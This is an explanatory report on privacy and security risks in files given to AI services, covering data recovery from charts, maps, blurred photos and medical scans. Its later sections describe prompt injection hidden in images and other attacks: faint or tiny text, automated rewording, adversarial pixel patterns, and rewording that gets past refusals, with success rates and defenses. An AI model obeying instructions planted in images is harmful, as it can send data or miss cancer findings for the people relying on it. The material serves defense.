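A KM-GPT record contains only a time, whether the patient died or was censored, and the treatment group. It has no name, age or hospital, and the row number is arbitrary, so nobody could identify the patients from such a list.

The risk is greater if the reader already knows someone in the trial. Suppose a man's former colleagues know he joined a cancer trial and died seven months later. If only one group has a death at seven months, they can work out which treatment he received. Trials also publish curves for patients with a particular biomarker, and one of those could reveal something about his tumor that he never told anyone.

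The risk of identifying a patient depends heavily on the size of the group. The groups in Ke and colleagues' study ranged from 14 to 792 patients. In a group of several hundred, a handful of people may have died in the same month, so a matching month is weak evidence that a record belongs to a particular person. In a group of 14, each death has its own step on the printed curve, which a reader can see without software. Rebuilding the records mainly makes it quicker to search many trials at once.

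Accuracy figures for these methods measure how closely the records reproduce the curve. They don't measure the risk of identifying a patient, which depends on what the reader knows about that patient.

### Dots on a map

On a dot map, each dot may be a patient's home. *Privacy Leakage from a Thousand Words* (Du, Pauskar and colleagues, 2026) shows that publishing such a map can be unsafe even when it covers a whole country and one pixel spans more than two kilometers. According to the paper, US guidelines for public health maps assume that maps at this scale are safe.

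The problem arises because software smooths the edges of a dot with gray pixels, whose shades together record the dot's position to within a tiny fraction of a pixel. Du and colleagues' program draws a trial map, compares its grays with the published ones, and moves its dots until the grays match.

On maps of the United States with 2,700 meters to a pixel, the method located the points to within about 1 meter on average if it had the same background map, and 2 meters if it didn't. Earlier methods, which look for the middle of each dot, were more than 200 meters off. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some detail, raised the error only to about 6 meters. Smoothed edges could reveal the height of a bar in the same way, so the error in the pay example could be smaller than $167.

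Du and colleagues also tested some defenses:

| Change before publishing | Average error of the recovered location |
|---|---|
| None | 1 m |
| Round coordinates to three decimals | 36 m |
| Move each point by 50 m | 50 m |
| Move each point by 100 m | 100 m |
| Turn off smoothing | 236 m |
| Round coordinates to two decimals | 401 m |

Turning off smoothing is less protective than it looks here. The error of 236 meters is about 0.09 of a pixel, and if that fraction held on a city map with 27 meters to a pixel, the error would be only about 2 meters. Moving the points left nearly every recovered location in the test almost exactly 100 meters from the true one, so a reader who knew the rule could search a ring of that radius around each recovered location. The ring would pass through many homes in a city but might touch only one in farming country. Varying the distance as well as the direction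 is safer.

Rounding coordinates works best if it depends on how many people live nearby. Du and colleagues offer a tool that keeps as many decimals as it can while leaving at least a chosen number of residents in the same map cell. For a minimum of ten residents, it kept 2.4 decimals on average, and two decimals correspond to about a kilometer. That is precise enough for a map of national trends, but it would have made John Snow's map of the 1854 London cholera outbreak, which traced the deaths to one water pump, useless.

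### Charts that bring their spreadsheets along

If a file contains the spreadsheet behind a chart, readers can get the values from it without measuring the chart. A pivot table, which summarizes a longer list, likewise keeps a copy of that list. The copy is hidden but easy to open, as the ICO warned public bodies in a statement quoted by Out-Law News.

The warning followed a case at Islington Council in London, which answered a freedom of information request with three spreadsheets that went onto a public website. Their pivot tables still held personal details of more than 2,000 residents. Local Government Lawyer's *Latest ICO fine for data breach highlights issues with pivot tables* reports that the ICO fined the council £70,000, or £56,000 if it paid early. According to the penalty notice, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *'Hidden' personal data disclosures in FOI responses results in £70,000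 London council*, anyone "with basic knowledge of Excel" could have revealed the data. The housing team should have copied only the values from the pivot tables.

Another London council used a pivot table to count empty properties and pasted the result into a new spreadsheet for three people with links to a national newspaper. Staff clicked on the new spreadsheet once to check for hidden data, but it still exposed 943 property owners, according to the National Law Review.

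ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is ‘hidden’* suggests pasting only a picture of a chart into a new document. A UK Government Security checklist also includes checking whether the file is larger than its visible contents would explain, which is a quick way to notice a forgotten spreadsheet.

A chart is harder to read than its source data, but the gap isn't large. In PlotGround, a coding agent answered 97.4% of questions correctly from the source tables and 90.0% from the figures. The clinic should always flatten a chart to an image before sending it, but this protects only the columns the chart doesn't show, such as the names beside the salaries.

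### Methods from official statistics

Statistical offices have developed methods, known as statistical disclosure control, for publishing figures about people without exposing anyone. The methods were mostly designed for tables, but *Quantitative Data*, a guide for people who check research results before release, points out that most graphs can be checked as the statistic they show. A pie chart, for example, can be checked as a table of frequencies.

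| Method | What it does to the data | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Merging groups | Replaces several people's values with one average or total | In a group of two, each person can subtract their own value |
| Minimum counts | Withholds any figure that describes too few people | A total or a second chart brings the figure back |
| Rounding | Shows $63,000 as, say, $65,000 | An exact total printed nearby narrows the range |
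| Adding noise | Moves each value up or down by a random amount | Repeated releases with fresh noise average out |
| Removing outliers | Leaves out an unusually high or low value | The total still includes it, or the axis still reaches it |
| Coarsening an axis or map | Uses wide bands, or regions instead of dots | Changing only the labels leaves the bars where they were |
| Exporting a flat image | Removes the spreadsheet behind the chart | Heights and positions are still measurable |

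The smallest count that can be shown depends on policy. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to British health and social data, sets its minimum at 10. Its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* applies the limit to tables, charts and text, and rules out anything with a lower count. Under this rule, researchers couldn't export a survival curve whose row of patients at risk ended in 7, 3 and 1.

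The rule also covers zeros, because a zero can reveal something about everyone in a group. If a chart shows that no one in a department passed a drug test, it discloses the result of everyone there. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* warns about such statements about whole groups, but it also finds that privacy and good statistics usually go together. For example, an average of many people with no extreme values is both safer and more reliable than an average of four.

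If the clinic published the same salaries every month with new random noise, a reader could average twelve charts and reduce the typical error to less than a third of its original size, since $1/\sqrt{12}\approx 0.29$. To prevent this, the clinic would have to generate the noise once and reuse it until the salaries changed.

Readers can sometimes work out the value of an outlier that has been removed from a chart. If the clinic drops the $100,000 bar but still prints total pay of $330,000, a reader can subtract the other four bars, which add up to $230,000, to get the missing salary. Even without the total, the axis may reveal the salary if the charting software set it to end at $100,000 to fit the removed bar.

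### Two safer versions of the pay chart

The clinic's five salaries are $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $50,000 and $40,000. Merging all five people into one group gives a single bar at the average, $66,000. A reader who knows the top salary can work out that the other four average $57,500, but not what any one of them earns. However, the chart no longer shows that the best-paid person earns two and a half times as much as the worst-paid. It would look the same if all five earned $66,000.

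The clinic might want to keep some of this by using two bars, one for the average pay of the two best-paid people ($90,000) and one for the average of the other three ($50,000). But the person on $100,000 can then calculate the other top earner's pay as 2 × $90,000 − $100,000 = $80,000. The group of three is better protected, though any two of its members could work out the third's pay by sharing their own.

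Rounding keeps all five bars but redraws them at the nearest $25,000:

| True salary | Rounded bar | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $87,500 to $112,500 |
| $80,000 | $75,000 | $62,500 to $87,500 |
| $60,000 | $50,000 | $37,500 to $62,500 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $37,500 to $62,500 |
| $40,000 | $50,000 | $37,500 to $62,500 |

Measuring these bars to a fraction of a pixel gives only the rounded values, and knowing one salary no longer lets a reader calculate the exact figures. The three lower-paid people can't be told apart, but they now appear to earn the same, when one of them earns 50% more than another. The two highest bars each still have a unique height, and in a clinic this small everyone can guess whose they are.

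Rounding would suit a chart of 50 people, where several would share each bar height. For five people, the average is better, and the clinic can put it in a sentence and leave the chart out of the file. An average over five people would still fall short of UK LLC's minimum of 10. If the summary doesn't need to mention pay, the clinic should delete page 3.

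## Protecting people in photographs, screenshots and medical images

The photograph of the reception desk on page 4 of the clinic's file could show a person or a vision model who visited the clinic, who works there and perhaps who was due later that day.

Faces, name badges and monitors are the obvious risks, but a photograph may also contain a handwritten note or a license plate, which can link the image to other records about a person. Shiny surfaces can reflect things outside the frame. In 2019 The Times reported that a stalker had found a Japanese singer's address from the reflections in her eyes.

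Screenshots rarely show faces, but they can include an account name, the titles of other browser tabs or a message notification. Many phones also save the GPS coordinates of each photo in its metadata.

### Working out where a photo comes from

Deleting a photo's coordinates doesn't hide where it was taken if the surroundings reveal the place. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, staging more than 100 of the scenes to resemble what people post online. They then tested how well 13 models and 268 people with little or no experience of the task could identify where the photos were taken.

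| | Photos answered | Median error on those | Within 564 m, out of all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

The distance in the last column is 1,850 feet, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define a precise location. GPT-4o has the smallest median error, but it gave answers for only about one photo in eight, probably the easier ones. Across all photos, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1,850 feet about three times as often as the people did.

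The models relied on building styles, plants, street signs, license plate designs and trash collection equipment. Photos built around reflections in glass and car bodies were the hardest, and the models came within the radius on only about 3.5% of them.

Expert players still locate Street View scenes more accurately than models do. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on the scenes from 42 championship rounds of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a scene is. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km, while the better finalist in each round averaged the equivalent of 70 km. The comparison is rough because the players had a map but only one minute per round, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

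Less experienced players do much worse. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience had average errors between 1,720 and 3,751 km, and leading models beat them. Their errors are far larger than the ones in California partly because the scenes could be almost anywhere in the world.

Mao and colleagues also cut every view to its top or bottom half. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%, so cropping away half a scene may hinder one model greatly and barely affect another. Luo and colleagues blurred the most informative clues, but this gave limited protection because other clues remained.

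### Inferring personal traits

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) uses synthetic data to test what models can infer about people from text alone and from text with images. The average score for inferring a person's sex rose from 18.5 to 92.9 when the models also had images, which is unsurprising because a photo usually shows a person's sex. Every model scored below 6 on income.

Pictures without people can also reveal private traits. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models inferred such traits from these pictures with up to 76.4% accuracy. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) examines whole collections of one person's photos and warns that models can infer abstract traits that the owner may not realize the photos reveal. Someone who checks a collection one photo at a time could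 easily miss these traits.

### Solid boxes, blur and pixelation

| Method | What stays in the picture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Solid box | The size and position of the covered area | Anything outside the box is still visible |
| Blur | Most of the original detail, spread over neighboring pixels | Software can partly reverse it |
| Pixelation | One average color per block | A reader can test it against a short list of candidates |
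| Cropping | Everything inside the new edges | The saved file may keep the rest |
| Synthetic replacement | Pose, expression and often clothing | Some tools leave traces of the real face |

Blur and pixelation both make a face hard to recognize by eye, but coarse pixelation destroys much more information. After blurring, a face 100 pixels wide and 100 tall still has 10,000 values, each a mixture of neighboring pixels. Pixelating it into a four-by-four grid of blocks leaves only 16 colors, and a huge number of different faces would produce the same 16.

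Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, used this difference to attack blurred pictures. Their program starts with random noise, blurs it with the same software and settings as the published picture, and compares the two. It then adjusts its guess thousands of times until the blurred versions nearly match. On license plates, a text-reading program recognized these shares of the characters:

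| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller blur | 35% | 88% |
| Larger blur | 26% | 60% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Pixelation, a single block | 22% | 22% |

The program scored 22% even when the whole plate was one color, perhaps because it relied on the fixed pattern of European plates. Pixelation therefore made almost all of the text unreadable, while reversing the smaller blur recovered most of the characters.

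The attackers in this test knew the exact software and settings, which some datasets publish. Mahloujifar and colleagues didn't try to recognize real people, for ethical reasons. But Aufschläger and colleagues cite another study that identified blurred celebrity faces with 95.9% accuracy.

Pixelation is less safe when the hidden content has few possible values. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a classifier on pixelated handwritten digits, and it recognized 83.5% of them from four by four blocks and 51% from two by two. The name on a staff badge at a clinic with five employees has at most five possible values, compared with ten for a digit.

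A solid black box resists both attacks and reduces classification accuracy only slightly. A model trained to classify photos was 75.9% accurate when the faces in its training pictures were visible, 75.1% with black boxes over them and 75.0% with blur. Boxes did slightly worse than blur when the task was to estimate people's poses. For a document that only needs summarizing, blur's main advantage is its appearance.

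### Replacing the face with an invented one

Replacing a face with a synthetic one can preserve the person's expression and gaze direction, which matter in fields such as traffic safety. The new face may still contain traces of the original, even when face recognition software cannot identify the person from it.

Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026), in *HYDRO*, trained a network on pairs of original and replaced faces to recover the original from the replacement. For five earlier tools, face recognition software could then find the right person in 72% to 100% of cases on average, depending on the tool and how strict a match had to be. Their own method adds noise to destroy traces of the original face and then cleans up the picture, which reduced the rate to between 2% and 8%. An attacker needs many pairs to train such a network, but anyone who can run a replacement tool can make them from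 public photos.

*NullFace* (2025) reports a rate of only about 0.3% after an attempted reversal. But the attempt applied a simple reverse adjustment to the finished faces instead of training a network to undo the replacement, so the test was probably much easier to pass.

Replacing a person's face also leaves the rest of their appearance unchanged. According to *ReGenHuman* (2026), software can link pictures of the same person through clothing, tattoos and background even when the face is perfectly hidden.

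Aufschläger and colleagues therefore replace the whole body. A vision model describes the person's pose and build, the system chooses clothing colors at random, and an image generator draws a new person. On a standard set of pedestrian photos, this reduced the share of searches in which re-identification software ranked the right person first from 62.4% to 16.9%, which is a large improvement but not full protection. The system merely blurs license plates, and the *Privacy Blur* results suggest a solid box would be better.

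### Checking what the saved file keeps

Cropping removes a person completely if the software deletes the pixels. In March 2023, Simon Aarons and David Buchanan showed that the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones often didn't. It wrote the smaller, cropped picture over the start of the old file and left the end of the old file in place, so the two researchers could recover part of what the user had cut off. Google fixed the editor, but that didn't repair screenshots people had already shared.

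Ordinary features can also leave hidden content in a file. A photo's metadata can include a small preview, which may still show the uncropped scene if an editing program doesn't update it. An iPhone's Live Photo includes a few seconds of video, so a box painted on the still picture doesn't cover the face in the clip. Some editing programs store a box as a separate layer that the recipient can switch off, and office programs often keep the cropped parts of a picture so that the user can restore them.

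The safest method is to export the finished picture as a new flat image without metadata, then check that copy. The reviewer can list its metadata, open any embedded preview and check that the file isn't larger than expected. A screenshot of the edited photo also omits most of the old data, but it lowers the resolution and may capture other things on the screen.

### Covering the whole object or only the private part

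Blind and low-vision people use AI assistants to find out what is in front of them, and they may photograph a bank card or a prescription without realizing it. An app could cover every private object before the model receives the picture, but then the assistant couldn't answer a harmless question, such as what kind of form the user is holding.

Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blanket Masking*, tested a narrower approach on 1,028 pictures that blind and low-vision people had taken of props such as fake credit cards. Their system finds the object, turns it upright, reads its text and covers only the high-risk details. It bases its risk scores on 5,906 news stories about identity theft, giving more weight to details that led to larger losses or exposed other information.

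| What the system covers | Share of the picture covered | Protection rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole object | 30% | 4.2 |
| All text on the object related to private information | 8% | 4.0 |
| Only high-risk details | 4% | 3.9 |

Models judged 11% more of the users' typical questions answerable when only the high-risk details were covered than when the whole object was covered. They also recognized the object far more often. For example, Qwen2.5-VL recognized it 65% of the time instead of 15%.

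The ratings suggest that this reduces privacy only slightly, but a good average can include complete failures. The system missed a name inside a letter in one picture and the name on a partly visible credit card in another. Some text was too blurry for the system to read but clear enough for a person.

The risk scores also count only financial harm. Pregnancy tests and condom boxes have no high-risk details by this measure, so the narrow method leaves them fully visible, although many people would rather expose their phone number than either of these. An app could reasonably cover whole objects by default and let the user uncover one when a question requires it.

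### Medical images

Hospitals store most scans in DICOM, a format that keeps the picture and a long header in one file. A clinic that wants to share a scan has to deal with three places that may reveal the patient's identity.

The header of a medical image file has fields for the patient's name, birth date and record number, the hospital, the doctors and the time of the scan. Some fields hold free text in which a technician might have typed a name, and manufacturers can add private fields that a general tool doesn't recognize. Deleting everything would be safe but would remove details that doctors and researchers need, such as the thickness of each slice. The header also contains identification numbers that link the images of one scan. A tool has to replace each number with the same new one wherever it appears, or the images will no longer be linked.

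Medical images may contain identifying text in their pixels as well as in the file header. Ultrasound machines often print the patient's name along the edge of the picture, and a scanned form may be stored in the same folder as the X-rays. The header can include a label that indicates whether the image has such burned-in text, but the label may be missing or wrong. A tool that cleans only the header will leave a name in the pixels visible.

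The anatomy in a scan can also identify someone. A head scan records the surface of the face, which ordinary software can turn into a three-dimensional image. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz and colleagues matched 70 of 84 volunteers to their photographs this way. Programs can remove the face from a scan, but this may damage data needed to study the eyes, jaw or sinuses.

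*Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025) reports the best recent test of tools for removing identifiers from medical images. The organizers put invented identifiers into real scans, so they knew where each one was. Ten teams completed the final test, which used scans of 322 patients. The score was the share of required actions that a tool carried out correctly, including both removing identifiers and keeping useful information. The teams scored between 97.91% and 99.93%.

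These scores are far better than those for document pages in *LeakageBench*, partly because DICOM puts most identifiers in labeled fields. But a scan can contain hundreds of images, each with its own header. If cleaning one scan takes 10,000 actions, a score of 99.93% means about 7 mistakes, and 97.91% means about 209. Many of these mistakes might be harmless, such as deleting a field that should have stayed, but one overlooked name is enough to identify the patient, so someone still has to check the result.

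### Why a refusal is not redaction

Some models decline to answer questions about a person's body or whereabouts. This makes casual misuse harder on a public service where strangers upload pictures of other people.

Models do not refuse consistently. In the tests for *Safe-LLaVA*, a training dataset designed to make models more careful about biometric traits, GPT-4o refused every direct question about traits such as age, race and weight, but still mentioned some of them when it described pictures in general terms. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused only 2.4% of the questions in one format and 8.6% in another. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

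Refusals are also hard to measure. When explicitly told not to reveal such traits, Qwen2.5-VL refused 8.5% of one set of questions according to one AI judge and 26.5% according to another.

A model has to decide how much to reveal about where a photo was taken. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, had people judge how much location detail a model should give for each of 1,200 photos. The judges might want a model to name the exact site of a famous landmark but say nothing about where a protest took place. GPT-5 revealed more than the judges thought appropriate 47.6% of the time. o3, the best of the 14 models, matched the judges' level of detail for only 49.7% of the photos.

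A general instruction to protect privacy can reduce answers that reveal too much but increase those that reveal too little. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on Llama 3.2 11B in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*. Answers with too much location detail fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, but answers with too little rose from 20.6% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity for each picture worked better, raising the share of appropriate answers from 38.7% to 54.3%.

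Users can sometimes get past a refusal with ordinary rewording. GPT-4o gave no usable answer for most of Luo and colleagues' photos, but when the researchers asked it to reason about the visual clues first, it answered 74% of the ones it had skipped.

In *Defeating Cerberus*, Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of open models to make refusals more consistent. The edited models refused 93.3% of requests for personal information on average. But by the time a model refuses, the provider has already received the whole picture, and anyone with a copy can look at it or give it to an unedited model. The clinic can treat refusals as a second safeguard, after it has removed whatever the model doesn't need.

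### The reception-desk photograph

Suppose the clinic wants the AI service to comment on the layout of its reception area, so it can't delete page 4. The photograph is 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 tall.

The clerk first crops away anything the question doesn't need, such as a window that shows the parking lot. Then there is a choice between covering only the faces, the badge and the monitor, or covering both people entirely:

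| Area | Narrow boxes | Whole-person boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 80 × 100 pixels | 300 × 900 pixels |
| Receptionist | 80 × 100 pixels, plus 40 × 25 for the badge | 250 × 400 pixels |
| Monitor | 160 × 120 pixels | 160 × 120 pixels |
| Share of the original picture | 1.9% | 20.3% |

The narrow boxes leave the patient's clothes, hair and build visible, so a neighbor might still recognize the patient. Being at this clinic may reveal something about the patient's health, so the clerk should cover the whole person. The receptionist's job is less private, but the service doesn't need the receptionist's identity either. Covering a fifth of the picture still leaves the counter, chairs and door that the question is about.

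The clerk should use solid boxes and cover the entire monitor, including text that looks too small to read, because a model or better software might still read it. The clerk should also check the glass partition and the polished counter for reflections of the patient or the screen. The clerk then exports a flat image without metadata, and a colleague who hasn't seen the original tries to work out who is in it. They can also ask a vision model to list every word and personal detail it can find, although an empty list doesn't prove that the picture is safe.

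The finished picture may still show which clinic it is, but the letterhead on page 1 already identifies the clinic, so the boxes only have to hide who was standing at the desk.

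## Screening images for instructions aimed at the model

A clerk may give a model a clinic's scanned invoice that has an instruction in pale gray text in the margin. Redacting private details doesn't remove the instruction, and a filter that checks only the clerk's typed request won't catch it. Because developers train models to follow instructions, the model may treat it as part of the clerk's request.

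Models don't obey everything they read in a picture, though. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may get less practice in following instructions from images than from typed text. If so, a model could read a sentence correctly and still treat it as part of the document rather than as a command. How far this protects the clinic depends on the model, the attacker's patience and whether the message is readable words, words too faint or small for a person to notice, or a pixel pattern with no words.

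### Readable words and the size of the type

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of black text on a white background, each 1,024 pixels square. They varied the type size, rotated or blurred some of the pictures, and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. The table shows how often each model complied, as judged by GPT-4o.

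| Version of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel type | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8-pixel type | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10-pixel type | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20-pixel type | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 20-pixel type, second run | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Second run, rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
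| Second run, moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Second run, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Typed text, no image | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Success rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levels off. The two runs at 20 pixels differ by almost five points for Qwen3-VL, so the small differences among the larger sizes are probably noise. The steep range matters more to the clinic because six-point print on a full A4 scan reaches older Claude models at about 9 pixels and newer ones at 16. A line that an older model could barely read may therefore become clear when the clinic upgrades.

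Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as less affected by rotation than Mistral, but in their figures rotation reduced the attack success rate by 54% for Claude and 49% for Mistral. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when an embedding model, which turns text and images into comparable vectors, placed the picture closer to its text. They suggest that this distance could help detect attacks, but it seems to measure mainly how legible the text is, and harmless images such as genuine invoices also contain legible text.

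The study is weaker evidence about injection than its numbers suggest. The user had told the models to follow the instructions in the image, so there were no competing instructions, and the three commercial models ran with their guardrails off. A low score therefore shows that a model refused harmful content, and the model might not refuse a polite request to change a supplier's email address. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have also been superseded.

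Chen and colleagues set a harder and more realistic test. The user asked an ordinary question about a document, and the attacker could only add a line of readable text at the top of the page. The attacker wanted the model to make a specific tool call, such as sending a message, or reveal a private detail that its developer had told it to keep secret. The private details came from synthetic personal profiles.

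| Model | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, after repeated rewording | Private detail revealed, after repeated rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |

An ordinary written instruction mostly failed. The higher figures come from an automated attacker that used the model's replies to reword the instruction, with up to 50 rounds of 32 attempts. Few people would go to that trouble over one clinic's invoices, but they may be able to reuse an instruction developed against another model. Of the instructions that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 43% also worked unchanged on GPT-5.5. All three models now have successors, which may resist better.

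### Faint and tiny words in medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested attacks meant to make a model overlook cancer. They used 18 images with confirmed malignant lesions, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They made 594 attacks on four models, placing the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image or in an image that came just before it.

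| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacks in images used large clear type, low-contrast type or tiny type. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, low-contrast and tiny type did about as much harm as large type. For the Claude models, low contrast reduced the miss rate, from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 14% is lower than Claude 3 Opus's miss rate without any attack, which shows how much results from 18 images can vary.

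All four models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe the models a hospital would buy now. The study does show that a person can look at a scan without noticing an instruction in it, then pass the scan to a model that reads the instruction.

Every image in the oncology study contained a lesion, so the study couldn't show whether an attack can make a model report something that isn't there. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested for both false reports and missed findings on short surgical videos. A caption that falsely indicated bleeding lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on ten clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%. On ten clips with bleeding, text that falsely indicated no bleeding, styled as ordinary device information, lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from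 80% to 50%, as much as a conspicuous caption did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%, and its output sometimes included a warning that an overlay didn't match the video.

These captions gave the model a false finding instead of a command, so a detector that looks for commands could easily miss them, especially since real surgical screens are full of captions.

### Pixel patterns without words

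An attacker typically designs a pixel pattern by running a model on their own computer and calculating how each pixel affects the model's answer. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to slant answers. The model LLaVA still answered questions about a falling stock chart sensibly, but one version of the image made it describe the fall as a chance to buy. The method also worked on models that couldn't read plain black text in an image, so it doesn't depend on hidden writing.

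These patterns work far less well on a model that the attacker can't examine. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tuned patterns on Qwen2.5-VL to change how an image-editing agent planned its work. The most effective patterns succeeded in 94% of cases on that model, but no version exceeded 14% on InternVL3, another open model, or about 1% on GPT-4o.

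Chen and colleagues found much the same with newer models. They tuned patterns on three open models at once, with no limit on how visible the changes could be, and never got the chosen output from any of the six models they attacked. Another published method reached a 10% success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro for tool calls and at most 1% everywhere else. The likely reason is that a tool call has to be exact, including the tool's name and every argument, whereas a slanted answer can take many forms.

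Readable and faint words are therefore the more pressing problem for a clinic that uses a commercial service. An organization that runs a popular open-weight model should worry more about pixel patterns, because attackers can download the same model and test attacks on it.

### Four ways to screen

| Method | What it can catch | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR followed by an injection classifier | Readable words, and some faint or tiny ones | Low, especially if the pipeline already runs OCR | OCR misses the words, or the words sound ordinary |
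| Vision-based classifier | Readable and faint words, signs and symbols | At least one more model call per image | It flags honest notices, misses most subtle patterns and may itself follow the picture |
| Compressing or otherwise altering the image | Fragile pixel patterns | Very little computing, but some loss of fine detail | Readable words survive |
| Training the model to treat image text as data | Potentially all three kinds | Only someone who can train the model can do it | Persistent attackers find wording that still works |

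An OCR pipeline can reuse the classifier that already screens typed prompts. OCR should run on the resized image that the model will receive, and at more than one contrast setting to improve the chance of catching faint gray text. The classifier's input should also label the text as coming from a document, because "Send the report to this address" is normal for a user to type but odd in the margin of an invoice.

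The OCR text should go to the classifier and not automatically to the model, which may follow an instruction pasted into its prompt that it would have ignored in the image. In the font-size study, GPT-4o complied with 36% of typed requests but at most 8% of requests in images. Chang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a step that transcribed the text in each picture before the agent planned. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of following misleading instructions rose from 5.5% to 36%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 11.5% to 29.1%. They write that this step moderately suppresses misleading behavior, but it did so for only one of the seven models, GPT-4o.

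A vision-based classifier processes the image itself, so it can use the position and appearance of the words as well as their meaning. Chang and colleagues tested one that flagged 88% to 100% of images with readable instructions, depending on the attack style. It flagged only 14% to 52% of images with pixel patterns.

A classifier that screens images for instructions is also a model reading an untrusted picture. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer and search the image for malicious content. This didn't solve the problem for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The only clear improvement came from telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ethically, which cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. A classifier that can only output "allowed" or "flagged" gives an attacker less to exploit than a second assistant that writes its own answer, but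 the picture may still influence which label it outputs.

Altering the image works well against attacks that use pixel patterns. Saving the pictures as JPEGs cut the success rate of Chang and colleagues' most effective attack from 94% to 3.6%, and reducing the number of color levels cut it to 2.9%. When they designed the pattern to change little under compression, 8% of attacks still succeeded. An attacker who tuned the pattern against the whole defense might do better.

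Neither change would remove the gray sentence. In the font-size study, even moderate blur barely affected Mistral. Heavy blur did affect it, but would also make an invoice's small print useless. Compression makes sense as an extra step for photographs because it takes little compute, provided the OCR runs afterward.

### What developers report about training

Training is the only one of these methods that could deal with the problem inside the model. Anthropic publishes figures for its own models. Those below cover agents that use browsers or operate a screen, and they don't separate attacks in images from attacks in text.

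VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have succeeded in practically all cases long before the 200th. Some cases must therefore be much harder to break than others, and the average success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed.

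Claude Opus 5 did much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks had succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try. The low figures don't contradict the 47% that Chen and colleagues reported for Opus 4.7, because they allowed 1,600 attempts rather than 15.

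Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with a classifier that can block a request and pass it to Opus 4.8 to answer. The results describe the whole service, so a developer who uses the model with different safeguards can't assume the same protection. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the clinic should look for results on the exact model and settings it uses.

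### Signs that an agent should obey

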